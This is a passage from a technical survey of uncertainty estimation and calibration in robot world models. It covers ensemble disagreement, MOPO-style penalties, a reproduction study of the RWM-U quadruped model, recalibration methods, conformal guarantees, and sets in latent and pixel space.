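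When there is only one long record, *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) resamples blocks of consecutive scores instead. In the paper's example with economic forecasts, allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the confidence band. The band had to be considerably wider still to hold at all horizons simultaneously. This extra width matters when someone compares two models at 20 horizons and reports the ones where the new model wins. The method's bands are still too narrow when dependence is strong and there are many scores to compare.

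For trajectory coverage, each run counts once, as a pass or a fail. If 18 of 20 independent runs stay inside their sets, the observed coverage is 90%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 68% to 99%. If 16 of 20 pass, the interval is 56% to 94%, which still includes 90%. If all 20 pass, it is 83% to 100%. Resampling the runs would give an interval of zero width in this last case, because every resample would also have 100% coverage. Estimating a coverage near 90% to within about 3 points takes almost 400 runs, however many steps each one contains.

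### Averages and rare states

Suppose model A is calibrated with a standard deviation of 10 mm, except near the wall, where the cart spends 2% of its steps. There the true position is on average 30 mm from the prediction, and the 90% intervals contain it only 9% of the time. Model B is calibrated everywhere, with a standard deviation of 11 mm. Model A's overall coverage is still 88%, and its average CRPS is 6.0 mm, compared with 6.2 mm for model B. Model A also has a slightly better average log score, even though the log score penalizes large errors heavily. A developer who compared only these averages would therefore choose model A, despite its poor forecasts near the wall.

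Averages also give more weight to cases with large errors. Pic and colleagues warn of this when scores are summed across locations or variables. If typical errors grow steadily from 1 cm at the first step to 20 cm at the twentieth, the first five steps, which matter most for avoiding an immediate collision, contribute only 7% of the total CRPS.

An evaluation should report scores, coverage and set size separately by horizon, region of the state space and policy. Results by horizon show how fast errors accumulate. The regions should include states where a mistake has serious consequences, even if they are rare in the log. Results for the policy that collected the data should be separate from results for the planner that will use the model, because of policy-induced shift.

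The groups must depend only on what was known when the model made its forecast, such as the starting state and the planned actions. Grouping by outcome can make a perfect model look bad. If every outcome follows the same normal distribution, the highest 5% of outcomes all lie above the central 90% interval, so coverage in that group is zero.

Each group also needs enough independent runs. If only four of the 20 runs go near the wall and all four stay inside their sets, the developer can be 95% confident only that trajectory coverage there is at least 47%. Starting more test runs near the wall gives a better estimate for that region, but the developer must then weight the runs by how often the cart really goes there when computing an overall average.

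## Experiments on ensembles and Bayesian networks with low-dimensional states

Many world models for robots predict a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities. In experiments on these models, disagreement between ensemble members is usually larger when the prediction error is larger, but it often understates the size of the error. Engineers have used this disagreement to train policies that work on real robots. It is a poor basis for a safety proof, because intervals built from it can contain the true state far less often than they should.

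### History: from PETS to the large comparisons

Much of the later work builds on PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS trains five probabilistic networks, each on its own random resample of the logged data. To evaluate a sequence of actions, it makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each one to a network. The network predicts a normal distribution for the next state, and PETS draws the particle's next state from that distribution. The planner picks the sequence with the highest average reward over the particles, carries out its first action, and plans again.

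Chua and colleagues measured reward and data use, not coverage. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 1/8 as much data as one leading method without a world model and 1/125 as much as another. Probabilistic ensembles did better than single networks and ensembles without predicted variances on three of four tasks. On the fourth, balancing a pole on a cart, a Gaussian process did slightly better, but it was too slow to run on the other three.

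Reward is a weak test of uncertainty estimates, though. In one version of PETS, each particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout, and in another it gets a new network at every step. Switching networks lets errors partly cancel, which can make the spread of a long rollout far too small. Yet the method of propagating uncertainty made only a minor difference to reward in these experiments.

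Researchers still use PETS. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases an emission-reducing controller on it, and *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses it to compare ways of training five-member ensembles.

Research on calibration under distribution shift began with image and text classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's confidence with one constant fitted to held-out data, worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion grew. Ensembles of ten networks performed best, though their calibration also got worse with stronger distortion. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks.

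*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised chips to sample the posterior as accurately as possible. Most earlier tests of Bayesian neural networks had used rough approximations. On five small regression datasets, the setting closest to a one-step dynamics model, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo usually had lower errors and better log scores than the alternatives. It also beat an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary test images. On distorted images it had the worst accuracy and log score of any method tested, despite the reputation of Bayesian neural networks for coping with distribution shift.

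*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explained why Bayesian networks can do worse than ordinary ones when test inputs differ from the training data. In one case the Bayesian network classified 44% of pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network. Some inputs never vary in the training data, such as the corner pixels of handwritten digits, which are always black. The weights on these pixels have no effect on the fit, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens a corner pixel at test time, each sampled network multiplies the pixel's value by a random weight. Ordinary training pushes such weights towards zero, so the pixel has little effect on the network's output.

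The same happens with any exact linear relation between inputs, which robot logs can easily contain. Suppose a controller always sets the cart's motor force to −2 times its velocity. The log then does not show which effects come from force and which from velocity, and a new policy that breaks the relation will make the sampled networks disagree. This disagreement would be a useful warning for the cart, although it only did harm in the image tests, where corner noise does not change the digit. An ensemble whose members all learned the same small weights might not give this warning, and a prior that suppresses such weights, which Izmailov and colleagues propose for images, could remove it too.

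*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison. It covers six tasks with realistic distribution shifts, such as wildlife photos from new camera locations, and uses a signed calibration error that distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. Ensembles were almost always less overconfident than single models, and were sometimes underconfident. They gave no benefit when the members were large pretrained language models fine-tuned on the task. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that members that start from the same weights end up too close together. Only one of the six tasks was a regression, and none involved actions or rollouts.

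### Uncertainty penalties and true model error

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed log, without new trials on the real system. To discourage a policy from exploiting errors in its world model, the 2020 algorithm MOPO replaces the reward r with

r − λu,

where u is the model's uncertainty and λ is a weight. In theory, the penalty should bound the effect of the model's error, which makes the penalised return a lower bound on the true one. In practice, u is a heuristic, such as the largest variance that any ensemble member predicts.

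In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) compared six of these heuristics with the model's actual squared error on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the transfer test, they trained the model on data from one policy and tested it on data from others. In the exploitation test, which was closer to real use, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed every state and action from these policies' model rollouts in the true simulator to find the error at each step.

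The table gives two correlations between penalty and error. The first is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order, and the second is Pearson's, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
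| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Variance of members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.16 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines disagreement with predicted noise, was consistently the best or nearly the best measure for ranking errors. On HalfCheetah, its rank correlation with error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the policy was exploiting the model, which is when a penalty matters most.

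Rank correlations were higher than linear ones for almost every penalty, but neither coefficient depends on the scale of the spreads. If the predicted spreads are 1, 2 and 3 and the errors are 1, 10 and 100, the rank correlation is 1 and Pearson's is 0.90. Dividing every spread by 1,000 changes neither. The results therefore don't show whether an interval built from the spread would have the right coverage.

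Lu and colleagues also used the penalties as alarms for the largest 5% of errors. A randomly chosen large error had a higher ensemble standard deviation than a randomly chosen smaller one 91% of the time. But the average precision (roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds) was only 0.40, compared with 0.05 for random alarms. The penalties were worse at detecting states far from the training data, partly because a model can predict some distant states accurately.

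Lu and colleagues tuned the type of penalty, its weight, the number of networks and the length of the rollouts. This raised the policies' average score on 12 benchmark tasks from 34, for their version of MOPO, to 65. On the tasks where they selected the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, the best weight ranged from 0.99 to 37. Rewards and ensemble sizes also differed between these tasks, so the range does not measure miscalibration directly, but it shows that an engineer cannot rely on a weight tuned for one task in another.

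### A robot's world model put to the test

The most detailed measurements of scale come from a reproduction of a world model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) added an ensemble to the same group's earlier Robotic World Model to make RWM-U. RWM-U predicts 45 numbers 50 times a second, including the body's velocity and the position, speed and torque of each joint. A recurrent network summarises the last 32 steps, and five small output networks each predict the next state from this summary. The model averages their predictions and uses their disagreement as the penalty u during rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

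Li and colleagues report that disagreement closely follows the trend of the prediction error, that the predicted variances capture aleatoric uncertainty, and that the model propagates uncertainty over long horizons, but they do not claim to produce calibrated intervals.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt the dynamics model and, before any training, checked that its losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. Singh then tested both the released trained model and new models. The released data contain ten 20-second episodes, which provide 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. For the main tests of the new models, Singh trained five versions, each without two of the episodes, so that every episode was held out once.

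One central claim about the original Robotic World Model held up. On all ten unseen episodes, training on the model's own rollouts gave lower errors at 368 steps than single-step training did. The average error was 5.9 times as high with single-step training. At one step, single-step training was slightly better on short stretches of data.

Disagreement also ranked errors well. For the released model, its rank correlation with the total error was +0.90 over rollouts of up to 100 steps. Errors and disagreement could both grow with time, so Singh compared disagreement with the step count, and disagreement ranked errors better at every horizon from eight steps on. It also ranked errors better than the size of the predicted movement did on 70 shorter stretches, although the planned test of that comparison on whole trajectories was inconclusive.

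The disagreement was far too small to use as σ. One-σ intervals set this way contained only 16% of the true values at one step and 4.6% over 100 steps, instead of 68%. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply σ by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100.

### Why the spread was too small

Part of the shortfall was present at the first step, when the model starts from the true state and no error has accumulated. At that step, the released model's mean squared error was 174 times what the disagreement among its members implied. Some shortfall is normal even when training works as intended, because disagreement leaves out noise and any error that all members share.

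RWM-U's design makes shared errors more likely. Its five output networks all use the same summary from one recurrent network, and each ensemble member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. If the summary omits something, such as a foot slipping, none of the five predictions can account for it, and the omission won't make them differ.

Singh therefore also trained ensembles of completely separate networks. In the table, the error ratio is the actual mean squared error divided by the value implied by the members' disagreement, so it should be 1. For the coverage figures, each member made its own rollout, which the released code does not do.

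| Ensemble | Test data | Error ratio at one step | One-σ coverage over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20 trajectories, possibly used in training | 174 | 33% |
| New model, shared network, five members | 4 unseen trajectories | 7.6 | 46% |
| New model, shared network, five members | 20 unseen trajectories | not measured | 42% |
| Separate networks, five members | 4 unseen trajectories | 2.6 | 60% |
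| Separate networks, three members | 20 unseen trajectories | not measured | 48% |

Separate networks came closest to the right scale but still fell short. They had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the improvement was too small to confirm with four trajectories.

The released code also prevents the spread from growing along a rollout. After every step, it averages the five predictions and feeds the average back to all members, so they all start the next step from the same state. Suppose five models of the cart differ by about 1 mm in the drift they predict per step, always in the same direction. Their predictions are about 100 mm apart after 100 steps if each model continues from its own, but never more than about 1 mm apart if all of them restart from the average, however large the accumulated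 error becomes.

Letting each ensemble member continue from its own predictions raised the released model's coverage over 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%, without new training. It also closed 75% of the gap between error and spread on a logarithmic scale. For example, an error-to-spread ratio of 16 would fall to 2. The remaining gap is consistent with the other two causes, which separate rollouts cannot remove.

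### A loss that favours zero variance

Each output network also predicts a variance σ², which should represent noise. Li and colleagues found it to be low and concluded that the robot's behaviour contains little randomness. Singh traced the low values to the training loss. The code draws a random prediction from the network's normal distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true outcome y. On average this loss is

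(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest at σ = 0, whatever the noise. If the cart's position has noise with a standard deviation of 10 mm and the network predicts the right mean, the average loss is 100 mm² with σ = 0 and 200 mm² with the correct σ of 10 mm. The negative log-likelihood, which PETS uses, avoids this problem.

Singh confirmed the derivation on artificial data with known noise. With the released loss, σ was 22 times too small, while with the likelihood it was within 2% of the true noise level on average. In the released robot model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error.

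This flaw did not cause the 4.6% coverage, because the penalty uses only the disagreement and the code discards σ. But it means that no part of the model's output represents noise, and adding σ to the disagreement would hardly widen the intervals. The problem appears to be uncommon. Singh inspected 13 public code repositories. Ten use the same method of predicting variances, which comes from PETS, and only one of those ten offers this loss as an option.

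### Rescaling by horizon

One multiplier cannot correct the released model's spread at every horizon, because the required factor grows from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. Singh fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth, holding out each episode in turn. One-σ coverage then came within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon.

The wider, two-σ intervals were still too narrow, containing only 84% of errors over 100 steps instead of the 95% expected for normal errors. The errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a factor that covers the right number of moderate errors leaves too many large ones outside the interval. An engineer who needs 95% intervals should fit the factor at that level. However, with one score per episode, the conformal method needs at least 19 episodes to give a finite 95% set, and this dataset has ten.

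Rescaling was less reliable for the new models on episodes they had not seen. Singh counted each unseen unit at each horizon as one case, and a rescaling factor brought coverage within the ten-point band in 72 of 180 cases. Pooled over all unseen episodes, coverage over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target, but it differed widely between individual runs.

All of these results come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the data amount to 0.13% of what the original work used for training. Nobody recorded which data trained the released model. If they included these ten episodes, the model's coverage on new episodes could be even lower, because the new models looked better at 100 steps when tested on their own training data. The first author told Singh that the released code is several revisions removed from the setup that produced the trained model, so the exact factors may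 not apply to the model behind the published robot policies. Singh trained no policies, so the practical harm from the miscalibration is unknown.

### Policies that used disagreement successfully

Li and colleagues did train policies, which worked on two real robots, ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. How well they worked depended heavily on the penalty's weight, λ. At λ = 0.2, the policies had high rewards in the model, but the robots walked unstably and often collided with things. At λ = 2, they stood still or made small, ineffective movements. At λ = 1, they walked well.

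On the real ANYmal D, the best policy scored 0.91 on a normalised scale. The policy that had collected the data scored 0.79, and one trained without a world model in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. The comparison with 0.88 does not isolate the value of uncertainty, because the best policy also learned from 200,000 real transitions. When trained without real data, it scored 0.82. The sweep over λ gives clearer evidence of that value, as do simulated walking tasks in which policies trained without a penalty exploited the model's errors and fell.

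Disagreement can also determine the length of a rollout. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduced MACURA, which trains a policy on short rollouts from an ensemble and stops each one when disagreement exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a multiple of the 95th percentile of disagreement at the first step, averaged over training so far. On most of the simulated robots tested, MACURA learned faster and reached higher rewards than two earlier ensemble methods.

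A constant error in scale does not affect MACURA, because its threshold scales with the disagreement values. If all the values were ten times too small, the threshold would be too, and every rollout would stop at the same step. But MACURA uses more than the order of the values. When Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced the threshold with an earlier rank-based rule, performance on a simulated humanoid dropped substantially. A likely reason is that ranks within a batch of rollouts cannot show whether the whole batch is accurate. Fixed thresholds also made learning unstable, because the acceptable level of disagreement fell during training.

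They prove that a policy that improves enough in the model also improves in reality, provided that the model's error is bounded throughout the rollouts. The algorithm uses disagreement between the networks in place of the unknown error. This is reasonable only if the networks can represent the true dynamics, and it misses the errors the networks share, which Singh measured.

### Ranking for control, scale for verification

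These experiments suggest that a good ranking can be enough for control when an engineer can find the right scale by trial. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 for a hard push, with a disagreement of 0.10, and 9 for a gentle push, with a disagreement of 0.05. With a penalty weight of λ, the penalised rewards are 10 − 0.10λ and 9 − 0.05λ, so the planner chooses the gentle push if λ is above 20. If all disagreement values were ten times smaller, the planner would switch at λ = 200, and the engineer would find a good weight in either case by testing a range of them.

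Such testing requires access to the real system or an accurate simulator, and it has to include weights that turn out to perform badly. Li and colleagues found a good weight in their sweep partly from trials in which robots collided. If a single collision is unacceptable, an engineer would need to know the scale before the first trial.

A single weight also cannot correct a scale error that varies between states or horizons. The factor for the released robot model grew almost fivefold between 1 and 100 steps. Singh points out that this growth may not matter for the penalty, which in MOPO is meant to reflect the one-step error at each state the policy visits. No experiment has yet tested whether a better-scaled penalty would produce a better policy for this robot.

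Verification needs uncertainty intervals of the right scale from the start. Suppose the released model's disagreement implies that the robot's forward velocity after 100 steps is within 1 cm/s of the prediction. If the average factor of 31 applied to this variable, the interval would have to be ±31 cm/s to reach even 68% coverage. A proof that covers only the ±1 cm/s interval would leave out most of the velocities the robot actually reaches.

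Even correct one-σ coverage would be far from sufficient, because it applies to each state variable separately, while verification requires a set for the whole state along the whole trajectory. If the errors in the 45 state variables were independent, all of them would lie within their 68% intervals at the same step about once in 34 million steps. Real errors are correlated, so this would happen more often.

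A good ranking can still help build such a set if the conformal score uses the disagreement as its scale. Ten unseen episodes are just enough for a 90% set based on the largest scaled error in each episode. However, this set would cover only runs under the policy that produced the episodes, and RWM-U is meant to train a new policy.

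## Experiments on recalibrating trained dynamics models

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's uncertainty to match its errors on held-out data, without retraining the model. An engineer can multiply every predicted standard deviation by one factor, or correct each predicted quantile separately. Both methods take little compute and usually bring average coverage close to its target on data like the held-out set. The best-known experiments on dynamics models fitted the correction to single steps, and such a correction generally fails on long rollouts.

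### Scaling by one factor

Temperature scaling of classifiers has a counterpart for models that predict numbers. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, keep the predicted mean μ and replace the standard deviation σ with cσ. They choose the c that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. With z = (s′ − μ)/σ for each transition, the average to minimise is

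ln c + (average of z²)/(2c²) + constant,

which is lowest when c is the root-mean-square of z.

In the first section's example, a network predicted standard deviations of 1 mm and 3 mm on the smooth and rough stretches of track, where the true values were 10 mm and 30 mm. The formula gives c = 10, which makes the 90% intervals correct on both stretches. If the network had instead predicted 3 mm on the smooth stretch and 1 mm on the rough one, c would be about 21. The 90% intervals would then cover every step on the smooth stretch but only 76% of steps on the rough one.

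A world model with several outputs can have a separate factor for each, as in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023).

### Correcting each quantile

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, introduced a more flexible method:

1. For each held-out transition, compute the probability integral transform u = F(s′).
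2. For each level p between 0 and 1, find the share of transitions with u ≤ p.
3. Fit an increasing function R to these shares. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the closest fit that never decreases.
4. Replace each new forecast F with R(F).

Suppose the errors in the cart's velocity are normal, but the model's standard deviations are half as large as they should be. With plenty of data, R has these values:

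| Level the model states | 0.05% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99.95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes below it | 5% | 21% | 37% | 50% | 63% | 79% | 95% |

The model's 90% interval, from its 5% quantile to its 95% quantile, contains only 59% of outcomes. The recalibrated interval runs from the model's 0.05% quantile to its 99.95% quantile and is twice as wide.

For normal forecasts, every quantile is μ plus some multiple of σ, so the map sets a separate multiple for each quantile. It can widen the tails more than the middle, or one side more than the other, but it cannot change which states have the widest intervals.

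The map can also run into rounding errors if σ is far too small. In double precision, u rounds to 1 for any outcome more than about eight predicted standard deviations above the mean, so the map treats all such errors as the same size. *Modular Conformal Calibration* (Marx, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) notes this problem and reports that using z instead of u was more stable.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the map on eight small datasets with an approximate Bayesian neural network. They measured calibration error as the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed levels. Recalibration reduced the average error from 0.12 to 0.03, while ensembles of five networks without recalibration averaged 0.13. Recalibrating a Bayesian linear model slightly increased its error on two of the eight datasets. They advise fitting R on separate data, but in these tests they reused the training set and reported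 no significant overfitting. Reusing the training set is risky for a network that fits its training data much better than new data, because R would then make the intervals too narrow.

### Recalibration inside reinforcement learning

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the quantile map R inside a learning loop. After each round of experience, their method adds the new data to the log, splits the log into training and calibration parts, retrains the dynamics model, refits R and plans with the corrected model. This early study compared each algorithm with and without recalibration, which isolates the effect of recalibration better than comparing different models.

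One task was to order perishable goods for a supermarket, using recorded sales of 100 products. The model predicted demand, and the planner chose orders to minimise the sum of wasted items and unmet demand. Recalibration reduced this sum by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793 units, although the paper's text gives the improvement as 14%. Without recalibration, the planner ordered too little. It wasted fewer items (1.0% of those shipped, compared with 2.2% after recalibration) but ran short more often (5.4%, compared with 2.8%).

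The other planning tasks were three simulated control problems, with a version of PETS as the baseline. Malik and colleagues added a small correction to each output of the ensemble and refitted the correction after every trial. The recalibrated ensemble did at least as well as the baseline on all three tasks. On HalfCheetah, it came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 steps, and Malik and colleagues report that it needed half as much data as the previous leading method.

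Malik and colleagues showed calibration only in plots and did not report the calibration error before and after recalibration, so readers cannot relate the size of the correction to the gain in reward. On the cart-pole task, the plots show much tighter intervals around the true state in early trials but almost no difference later, so recalibration may help most while data are scarce.

They also prove that, in a system with finitely many states, a calibrated model gives the correct value of a policy, averaged over the states that the policy visits. The model has to be calibrated on those states, so a planner that compares many policies would need it to be calibrated for each of them. The proof also requires the frequencies to be right separately for each predicted probability, whereas the quantile map corrects them only over all forecasts together.

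Later evidence on reward is mixed. In *HopCast*, Shahid and Fleming (2025) replaced the ensemble in PETS with a model whose multi-step predictions were better calibrated in separate tests. On four control tasks, its reward was within 3% of the original's. The comparison used published results for PETS instead of new runs, but it suggests that better calibration does not always produce a much better policy. Malik and colleagues had already noted that an uncalibrated model can still work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

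### Scaling in robust reinforcement learning

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) uses a single factor to recalibrate the dynamics model in RH-UCRL. RH-UCRL, a robust version of H-UCRL, trains a policy against an adversary that disturbs the system, for example by pushing on a robot's torso. After each episode, the method trains a five-member ensemble on 90% of the data, then searches between 0.01 and 100 for the factor that minimises the calibration error on the remaining 10%.

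RH-UCRL had clearly higher worst-case rewards than the other methods in the main adversarial tests. On the pendulum-balancing task, only RH-UCRL found a robust policy. But the experiments do not show how much recalibration contributed, because the simplified versions that Curi and colleagues tested changed how the agent and the adversary explore, not the recalibration.

The scaling also falls well short of their theorem's assumption that the band μ ± βσ has uniform coverage, as in the analysis of H-UCRL. The held-out 10% contains noisy outcomes, whereas the band should contain the true averages. It also determined when to stop training, so it was not entirely new to the model. The experiments set β to 1, and even a perfectly calibrated normal band of one standard deviation covers only 68% of outcomes.

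### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Levi and colleagues show that a model can pass a test of average calibration even if its predicted uncertainty is random. In their example, every outcome follows the same standard normal distribution, but the model predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails, whose width is the absolute value of an independent standard normal number. The outcome divided by this width follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so u is exactly uniform and the model passes the quantile test.

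Levi and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the mean squared error among all predictions with the same σ should equal σ². In practice, they group predictions by σ and check each group. The network that has the smooth and rough stretches the wrong way round would fail this test. A model that uses the same σ everywhere can still pass, so they also report how much σ varies.

A single factor cannot correct the shape of the error distribution either. Suppose the cart's position errors have a standard deviation of 10 mm on 90% of steps and 50 mm on the other 10%, when a wheel slips, and the model predicts the same σ for both. The result depends on how the engineer chooses the factor:

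| Factor chosen to | Coverage at 1σ (normal: 68%) | At 2σ (95%) | At 3σ (99.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the negative log-likelihood | 87% | 95% | 97% |
| Match coverage at 1σ | 68% | 91% | 95% |

A quantile map would correct all three columns on average. But if the wheel slips only on one wet patch, the map widens the tails everywhere, and the intervals are still too narrow on the patch.

A new policy can also undo the correction, for example if the cart starts to spend most of its time on the wet patch. Malik and colleagues reduce this problem by refitting after every round, but they draw their calibration set from the whole log. After ten rounds of equal length, only about a tenth of that set comes from the latest policy and none from the next one. The weights that correct conformal sets for covariate shift could also be applied here, but they would be just as hard to estimate.

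### Why a one-step factor fails at fifty steps

Suppose a model correctly predicts that the cart's position error grows by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 mm at each step. A test on single steps gives a factor of 1. If the errors at any two steps have correlation ρ, the total error after n steps has a standard deviation of √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)) mm. A model that treats the steps as independent predicts √n mm, so it needs a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

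| Correlation between steps | True standard deviation after 50 steps | Predicted | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 mm | 7.1 mm | 1 |
| 0.2 | 23 mm | 7.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50 mm | 7.1 mm | 7.1 |

This mistake is easy to make with an ensemble because, according to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), rollouts typically pick a new member at random for each step. A one-step test also misses the errors that build up when the model runs on its own outputs. The released quadruped model likewise needed a much larger factor over 100 steps than at one step.

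A separate factor for each horizon corrects the spread at each step but not the dependence between steps. In the last row of the table, the cart drifts at a constant unknown rate, so its errors after 25 and 50 steps are perfectly correlated. The model gives them a correlation of 0.71, and rescaling the errors at each step by their own factor does not change that correlation. The rescaled paths still wander instead of drifting steadily, so they can give the wrong probability for an event that depends on the whole path, such as the cart staying clear of a moving obstacle.

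### Learning the errors of whole rollouts

Yu considers multi-step validation essential if a planner is to shorten its horizon or switch to a fallback when uncertainty is too high. HopCast, Shahid and Fleming's method, applies this idea to recalibration by learning from the errors of complete rollouts. A network without uncertainty estimates first makes rollouts from known starting states. HopCast stores the error at each step with its context (the starting state, current state and step number). For a new prediction, a second network compares the context with 2,000 stored ones and draws 1,000 past errors, favouring those from similar contexts. The quantiles of these errors give the interval.

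Shahid and Fleming tested HopCast on five simulated systems, each with three levels of noise. Its average calibration error was 0.046, compared with 0.075 for an ensemble using PETS's trajectory sampling and 0.68 for moment matching. On one system, a model of a nerve cell, HopCast was less well calibrated than trajectory sampling at all three noise levels.

HopCast's intervals can narrow again later in a rollout if past errors in similar contexts were small, whereas ensemble intervals in the tests stayed wide. However, the context includes the step number, so the memory contains no directly comparable errors for steps beyond the longest stored rollout. An engineer calibrates HopCast by adjusting how widely it searches for similar contexts. This calibration gives no finite-sample guarantee.

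### When a rescaled interval is a conformal set

Scaling σ by the conformal threshold q̂ for the score |s′ − μ|/σ is split conformal prediction, so the usual conformal guarantee applies. A factor fitted by likelihood gives an interval of the same form, but its coverage depends on the error distribution having the assumed shape.

The sample correction is the "+ 1" in the rank of q̂, which *Local Matters* (2026), a paper on online forecasting, also includes. With 20 scores and a 95% target, leaving out the "+ 1" reduces the guaranteed coverage from 95.2% to 90.5%. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) adds that the engineer must fix every choice in the method before calibration. RH-UCRL's reuse of validation data would break this rule.

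The quantile map has a similar guarantee. Marx and colleagues analyse a version that assigns the ith smallest of n held-out values of u to the level i/(n + 1) and interpolates between them. They prove that, for independent data and continuous scores, the share of outcomes below each recalibrated quantile is within 1/(n + 1) of its stated level. Using i/n instead doubles the bound.

An interval has two ends, so its coverage can be off by up to twice the error bound for one quantile. With 99 held-out transitions, a recalibrated 90% interval is therefore guaranteed at least 88% coverage, while a conformal 90% interval is guaranteed at least 90%. In tests on 17 datasets, both kinds of interval reached their targets, and the conformal intervals tended to be slightly shorter.

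Both guarantees depend on what counts as one calibration sample. Suppose an engineer calibrates a 99% interval on 1,000 errors from 20 runs of 50 steps each. If the cart carries a different load in each run and the scaled error is constant within a run, there are only 20 different errors. The 991st smallest of the 1,000 is then the largest of the 20, and it covers a new run with probability 20/21, or about 95%. For this reason, Singh notes that a guarantee for the quadruped's horizon-specific factors would require exchangeable episodes rather than steps. Keeping coverage within ten percentage points of the target would require at least nine calibration episodes.

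## Experiments on latent and video world models

Many world models take camera images as input instead of a short list of measurements. Some predict the next images, while others compress each image into a latent state, a compact code, and predict the next code. For either kind, a set can have correct coverage and still leave out the cart's true position. Experiments have also found that ensemble disagreement can fall while the physical error grows, and that most video models assign the wrong probabilities to simple random events.

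### What a set covers in pixel and latent space

Suppose a camera films the cart in frames of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers per frame. The cart is a white block eight pixels wide on a black background, and each pixel spans about 3 cm of track. If the model places the cart one pixel too far to the right, the pixels along its left and right edges are completely wrong. A conformal set that limits the error of each pixel must let any pixel near the cart be black or white, so it also contains images with half a cart or none.

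Adding up the pixel errors doesn't help much. A prediction that places the cart 10 pixels off has the same total error as one that places it 50 pixels off, because in both cases the predicted cart doesn't overlap the real one.

A latent model avoids comparing pixels, but its distances depend on the encoder, the network that computes the code. Multiplying every code by ten makes all latent errors ten times larger but leaves the physical errors unchanged. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives an example in which the encoder turns a position x into the pair (x, Kx²). A prediction can get the first number right and still have an error in the second that grows without limit as K increases.

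A conformal set in latent space contains the next frame's latent code with probability at least 1 − α. The theorems for control methods that use such sets, such as *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) and *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), also cover the latent code. The sets in Mittal and Gupta's study of the Franka arm likewise bound image features, not positions.

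In principle, a latent set implies a physical one. If the image depends only on the physical state, the set of all states whose images have codes in the latent set contains the true state with at least the probability that the latent set contains the true code. But this set of states can be very large. A single frame does not show velocity, so the set includes every possible velocity. If the code omits the bricks on the cart, the set also includes every possible load.

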